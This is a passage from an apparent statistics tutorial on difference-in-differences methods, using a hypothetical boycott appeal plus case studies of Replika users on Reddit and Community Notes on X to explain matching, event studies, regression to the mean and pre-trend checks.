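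When two groups start at different levels and both averages change, their trends cannot be parallel in both counts and percentages. In the boycott table, the constant two-to-one ratio between the groups in the earlier weeks supports comparing percentage changes. Taking the logarithm of each user's count is a different calculation, and it fails for anyone who posted nothing because zero has no logarithm.

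Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that the choice of scale makes no difference essentially only when the population consists of people for whom reading is as good as random, people among whom the distribution of posting without the text does not change over time, or a mix of the two. The population in a study of a boycott appeal is unlikely to meet this condition, because readers differ from non-readers from the start and posting is rising in both groups.

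Data can contradict the assumption that trends are parallel on every scale. Suppose 5% of readers posted nothing in week −1, and the share of non-readers who posted nothing fell by 8 percentage points by week 0. Under that assumption, −3% of readers would have posted nothing in week 0 without the appeal. A negative share is impossible, so the assumption is false, and the analyst has to defend the choice of scale.

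A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a user posted about the boycott, raises a similar problem. Suppose the share who posted rose from 10% to 15% among non-readers and from 40% to 60% among readers. Adding the non-readers' 5-point rise to the readers' baseline makes C 45% and the effect 15 points. Another option is to assume that the odds, the share who post divided by the share who don't, would have grown by the same proportion in both groups. C is then about 51% and the effect is less than 9 points. Jun and Lee recommend working in percentage points first and reporting results on the odds scale as a check.

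They also turn the effect into two persuasion rates. On the percentage-point scale, 55% of readers would not have posted without the appeal. The appeal raised posting by 15 percentage points, so it persuaded 15 ÷ 55, or 27%, of the people it could have persuaded. Of the 60% who did post, 15 ÷ 60, or 25%, did so because of the appeal. These rates assume that the appeal put nobody off posting. If it did put some people off, but its average effect was not negative, these figures are the lowest values the rates could take.

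### The event study

With more than two weeks of data, analysts usually estimate a difference for each week in a single regression, called an event study:

Y_it = a_i + b_t + Σ β_r × D_it(r) + e_it

Y_it is the number of posts user i wrote in week t. The user effect a_i and the week effect b_t serve the same purpose as in the simple model above. D_it(r) is 1 if user i is a reader and week t falls r weeks after exposure, and 0 otherwise; r is negative for weeks before exposure. The sum runs over every r except −1, the baseline, and β_r is the difference-in-differences estimate for week r relative to that baseline.

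When every reader has the same exposure date and no rows are missing, the regression gives the same estimates as subtraction by hand. In the boycott table, β is −0.3 for week −4, −0.2 for week −3, −0.1 for week −2 and 0.5 for week 0. A pre-exposure trend check would detect the steady rise before exposure.

The regression also gives margins of error, but the ordinary formulas treat every row as independent. Someone who posts a lot one week usually posts a lot the next, so ten weeks of data on 500 users contain less information than one week of data on 5,000 users. Clustering the standard errors by user allows for any pattern of correlation among each user's rows. If whole forums were exposed to the appeal at once, the analyst should cluster by forum instead, because Roth and colleagues advise clustering at the level at which exposure varies independently.

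Correct clustering makes the margins of error accurate, but it cannot recover the information lost when outcomes are correlated over time. In *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, Ghose Chowdhury (2026) simulated studies of an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely an outcome varies between people). With 500 units and no correlation over time, 92% of the simulated studies detected the effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between one period and the next, which he considers typical of weekly platform data, 76% did.

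### Readers with different exposure dates

People are rarely all exposed to a text in the same week. Analysts long handled this by including one indicator in the regression that switches on when a user is first exposed, and reading its coefficient as the average effect. Roth and colleagues explain that this estimate can be badly wrong because the regression also compares people exposed later with people who have already been exposed.

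Suppose early readers read the appeal in week 0 and late readers read it in week 1, and neither group's posting would have changed without it. The appeal adds 0.5 posts in a reader's first week and 1.2 in the second. From week 0 to week 1, late readers' posting rises by 0.5, while early readers' posting rises by 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. Using early readers as the comparison group gives 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, a negative estimate even though the appeal increased posting in both groups.

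Persuasion may fade more often than it grows. The donation effect faded in the trial with professional canvassers. If the effect on early readers fell from 0.5 to 0.2 by the second week, the same comparison would give 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, which overstates the effect on late readers by 60%.

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid these comparisons by splitting the problem up. For users first exposed in week g, the effect in week t is

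effect(g, t) = (change from week g−1 to week t among users first exposed in week g) − (change over the same weeks among users still unexposed in week t)

The analyst computes this for each exposure week and then averages the results, giving larger groups more weight. One such average might cover everyone who is two weeks past exposure. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used the estimator this way on open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times.

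The comparison group can be people who never read the text or people who have not read it yet. Later readers probably resemble earlier readers more closely than never-readers do, and the study of households that began using ChatGPT relied on later adopters for that reason. But the group of later readers shrinks as its members read the text, and it may be empty by the final weeks.

Event studies have the same weakness when effects differ between early and late readers. Effects from other weeks can then distort the estimates for the weeks before exposure. Those estimates may differ from zero even when trends were parallel, or equal zero when trends were not, so checking earlier trends also requires a sound estimator.

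Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, had AI agents rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers to find out how often the problem changes published results. Switching to a Callaway-Sant'Anna-type estimator changed the sign of the estimate in 14.9% of comparisons. Only 3.9% of comparisons had both a sign change and a difference between the two estimates larger than chance would explain. The newer estimator's standard errors were 40% larger on average, so avoiding the problem makes estimates less precise.

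Business research, which includes many studies of online platforms, did worse in a similar exercise. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, found sign changes in 25.1% of comparisons, and in 10.2% the estimates also differed significantly. The disagreements were concentrated in a few papers, in data where units enter and leave, and in designs where every unit is eventually exposed. These percentages are rough because they come from only 28 papers. Still, users constantly join and leave platforms, so the business figures are probably the better guide for studies of readers.

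### Errors in recorded exposure

A log can show that a text was on someone's screen without showing that the person read it, and it misses people who saw a screenshot somewhere else. Suppose 20% of the recorded readers did not read the appeal, 10% of the recorded non-readers did, and the true effect is 0.5 posts. The appeal then adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to the average of the recorded readers and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to that of the recorded non-readers. The estimate is the difference, 0.35. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, give the general formula:

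estimate = true effect × (1 − share of recorded readers who did not read − share of recorded non-readers who did)

The formula applies when the recorded groups have parallel trends and the errors are random, meaning that people whose exposure was logged incorrectly would post as much as others with the same true exposure. It can also be used to calculate a range for the true effect from an estimate. If the two error shares add up to at most 0.3, an estimate of 0.35 means that the true effect is between 0.35 and 0.35 ÷ 0.7 = 0.5.

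Errors in recording who read are more dangerous when they are related to behaviour. Negi and Negi (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment*, show that parallel trends between true readers and non-readers carry over to the recorded groups if the errors are unrelated to how posting would have changed without the reading, but otherwise may not. For example, a log that misses people who mostly use the platform through an outside app could put a fast-growing set of users in the wrong group.

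Even when the recorded groups have parallel trends, the estimate can have the wrong sign if the log records the most affected readers as non-readers. For example, the keenest supporters might read the appeal in a private chat that isn't logged. Suppose they make up 10% of the recorded non-readers, and the appeal adds 2 posts to each one's total. Of the recorded readers, 80% actually read the appeal, and it adds 0.2 posts to each of their totals. The estimate is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.04, even though the appeal made everyone who read it post more.

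Denteh and Kédagni found the same asymmetry in simulations where the true effect was 3 and the people with the largest effects were the ones misrecorded. The estimate was 2.09 when a fifth of all people were wrongly recorded as exposed, and −0.44 when a fifth were wrongly recorded as unexposed. So in a study of readers, missing real readers is usually worse than counting some people who scrolled past as readers.

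### Messages that readers pass on

All of these calculations assume that one person's reading affects nobody else. But a boycott appeal is meant to spread, and its readers may write posts that lead people who never saw it to post more. If such posts caused half of the non-readers' rise of 0.2, non-readers' posting would have risen by only 0.1 without the appeal. C would then be 2.7, and the effect on readers would be 0.6 instead of 0.5. The method would also miss the appeal's effect on non-readers.

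Spillover can also make the estimate too high, if non-readers see that others are already making the case and so post less than they otherwise would. Restricting the comparison to people with no connection to any reader reduces spillover in both directions. But those people are probably less like the readers, so their posting is more likely to follow a different trend.

### Users who leave and posts that disappear

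Users also drop out of the records, and how much this harms the estimate depends on why they drop out. In Ghose Chowdhury's simulations, removing 30% of the observations at random did not bias the estimate, but it cut the chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD with 500 units from 82% to 74%. Removing 40% of observations from the exposed group and 20% from the comparison group also caused almost no bias, as long as the losses were random within each group.

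Bias appeared when people left because of their outcomes. If bad outcomes drove people out of both groups equally, the distortion cancelled in the subtraction, but if they drove out only exposed people, the estimate fell by about 0.05 SD. Something similar could happen after a boycott appeal if readers who posted angrily received abuse and closed their accounts. An analyst who dropped those accounts would lose some of the people the appeal had moved most. Recording zeros for the weeks after they left would instead measure the appeal's combined effect on posting and staying.

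Deleted posts similarly distort the estimate, even when every user stays in the table. Suppose a researcher collects the data months later, after readers have deleted a tenth of their posts from week 0 but nothing older. If 3.3 posts remain, readers originally wrote about 3.7, so with C at 2.8 the effect was 0.9, not the estimated 0.5. Collecting posts as they appear avoids this problem, but the researcher has to start before the appeal comes out.

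## Matching readers with similar non-readers

Difference-in-differences needs non-readers whose posting changed by as much as the readers' posting would have changed without the text. Using every non-reader is often a poor choice, though it is the simplest. Matching selects or weights non-readers so that they resemble the readers before exposure.

In the boycott example, suppose that members of activist forums make up 60% of readers but only 10% of non-readers.

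| Average boycott posts per non-reader | Week −4 | Week −3 | Week −2 | Week −1 | Week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activist forum members (10%) | 2.80 | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.64 | 4.20 |
| Everyone else (90%) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| All non-readers | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

From week −1 to week 0, posting rose by 0.56 among non-readers who were activists and by 0.16 among other non-readers. If 60% of non-readers had been activists, as among readers, their posting would have risen by 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.4. Readers' posting rose by 0.7, so the estimated effect is 0.3 posts, compared with 0.5 from plain difference-in-differences.

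### Matching on the chance of exposure

With hundreds of characteristics, hardly any two users are alike in all of them, so analysts often match on a single number, the propensity score. This is the estimated probability that someone with given characteristics is a reader. If the example has 1,000 readers and 9,000 non-readers, 600 of the 1,500 activists read the appeal, so their score is 0.40. Of the other 8,500 users, 400 read it, so their score is about 0.05. When there are many characteristics, a logistic regression estimates the score from all of them.

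The analyst then pairs each reader with a non-reader who has nearly the same score, or compares the two groups within bands of similar scores, as Gordon and colleagues did with Facebook adverts. Averaging the differences across bands, weighted by the number of readers in each, gives the effect on readers. If the score is accurate, readers and non-readers who share it have the same mix of recorded characteristics on average, though any two individuals can be very different.

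Matching can't balance characteristics that nobody recorded. Adding difference-in-differences helps because it subtracts out lasting differences that the matching missed. *The effects of patient education programs on medication use*, a study of patients with asthma and chronic lung disease, combined the two methods for this reason. The combination can't correct for something that changes in one group after the matching, such as a new illness.

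### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, combined the two methods to study Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. They studied companionship, not deliberate persuasion, so their results do not show how far an AI-written appeal changes behaviour. But Replika's users chose their own exposure, a problem that a study of such appeals would also face. The study also measured real behaviour on a live platform, using what people wrote on Reddit over two years.

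The researchers began with 47,923 posts by 10,643 people on r/replika, a forum for Replika users, from January 2023 to February 2025. They counted the 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" as active users. Each person's exposure date was the date of their first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums. The researchers then collected what each person had written on Reddit in the year before that date and the year after.

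The researchers used three comparison groups: 13,383 people from forums about ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 13,016 from forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and 10,055 general users who had posted about films or cute animals but not about AI assistants. General users had no natural exposure date, so they gave each one a date that followed the pattern of the Replika users' dates and fell on a day when that person had posted.

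The researchers calculated each person's propensity score from how much they posted, their use of 500 common words, the psychological categories their words fell into, and how often their earlier posts showed signs of loneliness or poor mental health. They sorted people into 100 bands by score, then removed people with extreme scores and bands with fewer than five people from either group. That left 70 bands containing 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. The results therefore exclude more than two fifths of the Replika users, probably including many who were least like anyone in the comparison groups.

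Text classifiers, which were about 90% accurate in tests, flagged posts that showed signs of distress. The table gives the difference-in-differences estimates, which appear to be in percentage points of a person's posts.

| Signs of | Compared with chatbot forum users | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with general users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
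| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Stress | +0.65 | +1.35 | +2.12 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |

An increase of 0.5 points is one more flagged post in every 200. The researchers also report relative differences, which sound much larger. For loneliness they were 63% to 106%, so lonely posts must have been rare to begin with. Replika users' language also became more focused on other people, relative to all three groups. Some results depended on the comparison group. For example, posting frequency fell relative to chatbot forum users but rose relative to voice-assistant users.

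To check the matching, Yuan and colleagues divided the difference between the groups' averages on each characteristic by that characteristic's standard deviation. Matching reduced the largest difference from 0.42 to 0.23, just below their limit of 0.25. That limit is lenient. In *The impact of in-situ urbanization on residents' health*, which also matched people before using difference-in-differences, every difference left after matching was below 0.10.

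The researchers inspected plots of the year before exposure and saw no systematic divergence in the trends, but they did not report a numerical test. The plotted curves are smoothed, which can hide a sharp rise in the last weeks before someone joined a Replika forum. The curves are also on a logarithmic scale, which shows proportional changes, whereas the regression measured absolute ones.

### Whether Replika caused the change

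A person's first post in a Replika forum can come before or after they start using Replika. In one post that Yuan and colleagues paraphrase, the writer had already had a companion for a year. In another, someone who was losing friends asked whether Replika could help and was worth the cost. If these were the writers' first posts, the recorded exposure date was a year late for the first writer and probably early for the second. A late date makes the estimate of a lasting effect too small, as it does when a log records reading too late.

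Selecting people by the phrase "my Replika" causes a different problem, because they could qualify by writing it long after their exposure date. Someone who tried the app, posted one question and lost interest would probably be left out, so the estimate describes people who became attached enough to write about a Replika of their own.

Loneliness may also lead people to Replika. Participants in the researchers' 18 interviews often described turning to AI companions during loneliness, grief or a break-up, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026), a news release from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT). *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, another companion service, and found that people with smaller social networks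 were more likely to use it mainly for companionship. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found that people who felt less socially connected later increased their use of social chatbots. Increased use also predicted more loneliness on a single-question measure, but did not significantly predict a loss of connection on a broader measure.

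Matching and subtraction can deal with lifelong loneliness much better than with a break-up in the month someone joins. The break-up could cause both the move to Replika and a year of sadder posts. If someone joined when the worst was already over, Replika would instead appear to have helped. Events at the company could matter too. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed its erotic role-play feature, which distressed many users and may have brought some to the forums for the first time.

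Posts in the Replika forums may also explain part of the result. A person's exposure date is the date of their first post in one of these forums, so none of their earlier posts are from there. Yuan and colleagues do not mention removing the forum posts before measuring people's language. Suppose 5% of a person's later posts are in Replika forums, and the classifier flags 12% of those as lonely but only 2% of the person's other posts. The flagged share then rises by 0.05 × (12 − 2) = 0.5 percentage points, about the size of the reported effect, even if the person is no lonelier than before. The increased focus on other people could arise in the same way, since Replika forums are largely about relationships. The researchers could test this explanation by counting only posts in forums where the person was active before exposure.

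Yuan and colleagues answer some of these objections. They matched on earlier mental-health language to make the groups comparable, used difference-in-differences to remove stable unrecorded differences, and chose several comparison groups to separate the effects of Replika from those of AI use in general. They also acknowledge that the study cannot establish "true causality", that life events could have influenced the results, and that people who post about Replika are probably more engaged than most of its users. The news release makes a stronger claim, calling the work one of the first causal, long-term examinations of the subject.

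They also argue that assigning companions at random would be neither practical nor ethical. However, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health among the 183 participants. The trial does not contradict the Reddit findings, because it was short and too small to detect modest effects reliably, and its participants had not sought out a companion themselves.

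Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 439 Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey had lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being at the first. But the researchers measured this engagement and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness during the year could have increased chatbot use, rather than the reverse.

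The Reddit data are fairly good evidence that people's posts contained more signs of distress, relative to the comparison groups, after they joined a Replika forum, but much weaker evidence that Replika made people more distressed.

### How matching can create an effect

Yuan and colleagues matched people partly on earlier values of the outcomes they studied, such as loneliness language. Such matching can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose the boycott example had no upward trend, and readers averaged 2.6 posts a week and non-readers 1.3, week after week. If the appeal has no effect, difference-in-differences without matching correctly gives zero.

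Now suppose the analyst matches on posts in one noisy week, so that the matched readers and non-readers both averaged 2.0. For these readers it was a quiet week, 0.6 below their group's stable average. For the non-readers it was a busy one, 0.7 above theirs. If half of each deviation persists, the averages in the next week are:

- readers: 2.6 − 0.3 = 2.3
- non-readers: 1.3 + 0.35 = 1.65

The two groups were equal and now differ by 0.65, which the analyst would attribute to the appeal. The cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be closer to average the next time. The level at which the analyst matches makes no difference to the size of the error:

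false effect = gap between the stable averages × (1 − share of each deviation that persists)

Here that is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Daw and Hatfield (2018), in *Matching and Regression to the Mean in Difference-in-Differences Analysis*, showed the problem in simulated data where the true effect was zero. When the groups differed in their earlier outcome level, matching on that level biased an estimate that was unbiased without matching. The bias was larger when the groups started further apart and when outcomes were less stable over time. Matching on other characteristics that change over time also caused bias. When the groups differed only in their earlier trend, the unmatched estimate was already biased, and matching did not add to the bias.

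Regression to the mean could have produced the pattern in the Replika results. Yuan and colleagues list a change for each group, apparently the proportional change from the first year to the second. If so, loneliness language rose by only 3% among Replika users but fell by 43% among chatbot forum users, 47% among voice-assistant users and 30% among general users, and nearly all of the difference comes from the comparison groups. People chosen because their posts were as lonely as Replika users' may have been having an unusually lonely year, and would tend to return to normal afterwards.

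Regression to the mean is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It does not fit the rise in signs of depression and anxiety among voice-assistant users, and a year of posts is less noisy than a week. A simple check is to repeat the analysis without matching, as *A Quasi-Experimental Study of the Effects of Pre-Kindergarten Education on Pediatric Asthma* did, and see how much the estimate changes.

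### When matching on past behaviour helps

Matching on past behaviour works well when past behaviour led to exposure. Suppose that readers and non-readers have the same long-run average, and that a feed shows the appeal to whoever happened to post most last week. Readers posted 2.6 times that week and non-readers 1.3 times. If half of each group's deviation from the average persists, plain difference-in-differences has an error of (0.5 − 1) × 1.3 = −0.65, by the formula from Ghanem and colleagues. Comparing readers with non-readers who posted equally often last week gives the correct answer, zero, because both groups are returning to the same average.

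The same two numbers, 2.6 and 1.3, can require opposite methods, and the wrong choice makes the estimate 0.65 posts too high or too low. The analyst therefore has to know something about why people saw the text. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* explains that matching on past outcomes relies on its own assumption, that among people with the same past outcomes, exposure is unrelated to what they would otherwise have done next. This is believable when a feed ranks by recent activity, but not when people read because of a lasting interest that one week's posts measure badly.

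*Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (Ham and Miratrix, 2022) covers the case where a lasting trait makes people more likely to be exposed and the trait's influence on the outcome changes over time. Whether to match then depends on reliability, the share of the variation within a group that reflects lasting differences between people. In the example, half of each deviation persists, so matching on one week gives a reliability of 0.5 and a false effect of 0.65. If each week's noise is independent, matching on two weeks raises reliability to 0.67 and reduces the false effect to 0.43. With three weeks, reliability is 0.75 and the false effect is 0.33. With nine weeks, they are 0.9 and 0.13.

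Suppose that, without the appeal, news about the company would have widened the gap between readers and non-readers from 1.3 to 1.6 posts. Plain difference-in-differences would be wrong by 0.3 posts. Matching on past posts would be wrong by 1.6 × (1 − reliability), which is 0.8 posts after matching on one week and 0.16 after matching on nine weeks. Matching has the smaller error only if reliability is above 1.3 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.81.

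Ham and Miratrix tried their rule on a study of Missouri schools that had lost their principal. With six earlier years of test scores, reliability was 0.937, just above the 0.936 threshold for matching on past scores. Matching on past scores removed an estimated 0.0027 of bias, compared with 0.012 from matching on characteristics such as enrolment and pupils' poverty. The published effect was −0.035. A school's average score is far steadier than one person's weekly posts, so studies of platform users will often have lower reliability.

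Matching on fixed characteristics is much less risky, and Ham and Miratrix recommend it as a default. It can still make an estimate worse if it removes one of two errors that had been cancelling each other out.

### Weighting non-readers to reproduce the readers' past

Synthetic control matches the past posting of the readers as a group instead of finding a partner for each reader. The analyst looks for non-negative weights on the non-readers, adding up to one, that bring their weighted average as close as possible to the readers' average in every earlier week. In the table of activists and other users, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the readers' 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 exactly. The estimate of C is the weighted average for week 0, 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 3.0, and the effect is 0.3. Propensity-score matching gave the same answer but required knowing how many readers were activists, whereas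 synthetic control found the 60% from past posting alone.

Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, combine this approach with difference-in-differences. Their weights only have to make the two groups' earlier paths parallel, so a constant gap can remain, and a penalty spreads the weights over more of the comparison group. They also weight the earlier periods, favouring those that best predict what the comparison group did later. The estimate is

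(R after − weighted R before) − (weighted N after − weighted N before)

where R is the readers' average and N the weighted average of non-readers.

The choice of method can change the estimate a great deal. Arkhangelsky and colleagues re-examined California's 1989 rise in cigarette taxes, using 38 other states for comparison. They estimated the effect in packs per person per year at −27.4 (standard error 16.4) with difference-in-differences, −19.8 (7.7) with synthetic control and −13.4 (7.6) with their combined method. California's sales had not been moving in parallel with those of other states, so the first estimate is probably too large. The researchers usually trust the combined method more when it disagrees with synthetic control, but no experiment exists to check which estimate is right.

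*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), which applies the combined method to occupations, notes that the method needs a complete record for every unit in every period. This is a practical obstacle for platform data because users who join late or leave early do not have complete records.

A close match to the readers' past behavior also doesn't guarantee a close match in the week of exposure. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) sets out the assumption that weights which reproduce the readers' earlier trends also reproduce what their later trend would have been without exposure. Several sets of weights may fit the past equally well but imply different effects. The data then support a range of effects, not a single number. Ham and Miratrix point out that regression to the mean applies here too, especially when there are few earlier periods to fit.

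After any of these procedures, checking trends in the weeks used for matching proves little, because the analyst chose the comparison group to match the readers in those weeks. Suppose the analyst in the example with stable averages matches on all four earlier weeks. Reliability is then 0.8, and the false effect is 1.3 × 0.2 = 0.26. A plot would show no gap for four weeks and then a jump of 0.26 in week 0, as if the appeal had worked.

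Weeks left out of the matching are more informative. When the analyst matches on week −1 alone, the expected averages in week −2 are 2.3 and 1.65, the same as in week 0, because an unusual week differs from the weeks before it as well as the weeks after it. A gap that disappears only in the matched week is therefore a warning of regression to the mean.

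## Checking the trends before exposure

A pre-exposure trend check tests whether selection bias was steady before anyone read the boycott appeal. It uses the event-study coefficients for the weeks before exposure, shown in the second row of this table.

| Boycott posts per user | Week −4 | Week −3 | Week −2 | Week −1 | Week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between readers and non-readers | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
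| Gap relative to week −1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Change in the gap since the week before | | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

The gap was already growing by 0.1 a week before the appeal. If the trends had been parallel, the second row would be zero up to week −1. At that rate of growth, the gap would have reached 1.4 in week 0 without the appeal, and the effect would be 0.4 posts, not 0.5.

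On the percentage scale there is no drift, and the estimate is 0.3 posts. An analyst who picks whichever scale passes makes the check much weaker, because the data have two chances to pass.

### Single weeks and the joint test

Real gaps contain chance variation, so each coefficient has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error. Suppose the standard error is 0.12 for every week in the second row. The week −4 coefficient is then 2.5 standard errors from zero. If the trends were parallel, chance would produce a value at least that far from zero about 1% of the time (p = 0.01). The other two coefficients could easily be due to chance.

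Judging each week separately can raise false alarms and can also miss a real drift. With three weeks, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level can be as high as 14%, and with 27 daily coefficients an analyst should expect one or two. Several small deviations can together be good evidence of a drift even when none is convincing alone.

A joint test combines all the earlier coefficients into one number. If chance errors are independent from week to week, it is

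joint statistic = sum of (each earlier gap − average earlier gap)² ÷ variance of the chance error in one week's gap

Each coefficient contains the errors of two weekly gaps, so the variance for one gap is 0.12² ÷ 2 = 0.0072. The earlier gaps average 1.15, and their squared distances from that average add up to 0.05. The test statistic is 0.05 ÷ 0.0072 = 6.9. If the trends were parallel, a test of three coefficients would give a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time. The joint test therefore passes (p = 0.07), although week −4 fails on its own.

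The joint test covers every possible pattern of deviation, so it is less sensitive to any particular one. A straight line fitted through the same four gaps has a slope of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.038 (p = 0.008). If steady drift is the main worry, the slope is the better test, but the analyst has to choose it before seeing the results.

### Plotting the coefficients

Most studies present the check as an event-study plot, with time along the bottom, a point for each coefficient with a bar for its margin of error, and the baseline fixed at zero. If the trends are parallel, the points before exposure lie flat at zero. A drift unrelated to the text appears as a straight slope that continues through the exposure date. The boycott plot would have both a slope and a jump, since the points climb by 0.1 a week to zero and then rise by 0.5.

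A line that is flat but away from zero usually means the baseline week was unusual. Suppose the gap had been steady at 1.3, but some people read a leaked copy of the appeal in week −1 and the gap rose to 1.5. The coefficients for weeks −4, −3 and −2 would then all be −0.2.

Some software plots the table's bottom row instead of the middle one for the weeks before exposure. The points are then 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, so a steady drift looks like a flat line slightly above zero and is easy to mistake for parallel trends. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, showed how misleading this can be by simulating 100 units, half of them treated. The treatment had no effect, and the gap between treated and untreated units grew steadily before and after it. The ordinary event-study regression correctly gave a nearly straight line.

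The standard R software for Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator gave a flat line that bent upwards at the treatment date, as if a growing effect had begun. By default, it compares each pre-treatment period with the period before it, but compares every post-treatment period with the last pre-treatment period. A program for another recent estimator compared pre-treatment periods with the first period, and post-treatment periods with the average of all pre-treatment periods. Its plot rose and then dropped abruptly at the treatment date.

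The boycott example gives the same three pictures if the appeal has no effect and the gap goes on growing to 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6:

| Plotting convention | Week −4 | Week −3 | Week −2 | Week −1 | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week −1 as baseline throughout | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Week-to-week changes before exposure | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
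| First week as baseline before exposure, earlier average after | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Roth recommends using one baseline for all periods, which is an option in the Callaway–Sant'Anna software. He also mentions that week-to-week changes may make early reactions easier to detect. With the leaked copy, the changes would be 0, 0 and 0.2, which identifies the week of the leak. Analysts can make both plots, as long as they do not look for a jump in the one that mixes conventions.

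The plot is also harder to interpret when people are exposed on different dates. If everyone's records begin in the same calendar week, people who read the appeal later have more weeks of data before exposure. The leftmost points then describe only late readers, and an apparent drift may just be a change in who is included. Roth suggests also plotting each exposure group separately, or keeping only units with, for example, at least three periods of data both before and after exposure.

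### Corrected authors on X

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026), a preprint revised in November 2026, shows how the check works with real users. It examines whether people on X post differently after the platform displays a Community Note on one of their posts. Contributors propose these notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note when contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The study concerns corrections in general, not AI-written persuasion, but in both cases people see a text on a live platform without being randomly assigned to it, and the platform records what they do next.

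The researchers followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and four weeks after 57,935 events. In about half of the events, X displayed a note on a post. In the rest, contributors had proposed a note on a similar post, but X did not display it. The researchers gave each of these posts a pretend correction time, with the same delay after publication as the real note on the matching post.

Average posting rose in both groups shortly before the correction. Chuai and colleagues point out that this may be partly due to how they lined up the data, because X can display a note only after the author has posted something. Someone who posts once a week on average, at random times, will average two posts in a week chosen because it contains a particular post. The next week they return to an average of one, so the correction seems to have halved their posting. The matched posts mostly solve this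 problem because they create the same rise in the comparison group. A comparison with ordinary accounts on random dates would have produced a false trend before the correction and a false drop after it. Studies that line up users by their first request to a chatbot on a platform face the same problem if the request counts as a post.

The main analysis covers first corrections. The table shows the number of original posts relative to week −1 and to the comparison group. There is no week 0 because weeks are counted from the moment of correction.

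| Corrected authors included | Week −4 | Week −3 | Week −2 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with no further correction within four weeks | −2.5% | +0.2% | −0.2% | −2.2% | −0.6% | +0.2% | 0.0% |
| Also those corrected again within four weeks | −3.8% | −1.3% | −1.3% | −0.9% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.1% |

In the first row, no week differs significantly from the baseline. In a daily version of the check, none of the 27 coefficients is significant either, and the joint p-value is 0.354. Over the four weeks after a correction, the estimated change in posting was −0.1%, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 2.6%.

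In the second row, the week −4 coefficient is statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the joint test of the three earlier weeks is not (p = 0.154). The joint test is the better guide, because one p-value just under 0.05 among three is weak evidence that the trends differ. However, its result is not strong evidence that they are parallel either. The estimates rise slowly from −3.8% to +1.1% with no clear break at the correction, which looks more like a small drift than an effect. If the drift is real, it could be hiding a slight reduction in posting.

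Neither row is clearly better. An author who posts more after a correction has more chances to receive another, so the first row may leave out some of the authors who reacted most. The second row keeps them but still includes only comparison accounts that had no correction in the same weeks. This may leave out some of the busiest comparison accounts and push the estimates up.

The average covers authors who responded differently. Chuai and colleagues used a language model to score how misleading each author's posts had been in the four days before the correction. Among the quarter of authors with the most misleading posts, posting rose by 10.2% after a first correction (95% interval 3.6% to 17.2%), while the others showed no detectable change. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for having tested 14 characteristics. These authors also wrote an estimated 8.3%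 more misleading posts, but this result was no longer significant after a similar adjustment.

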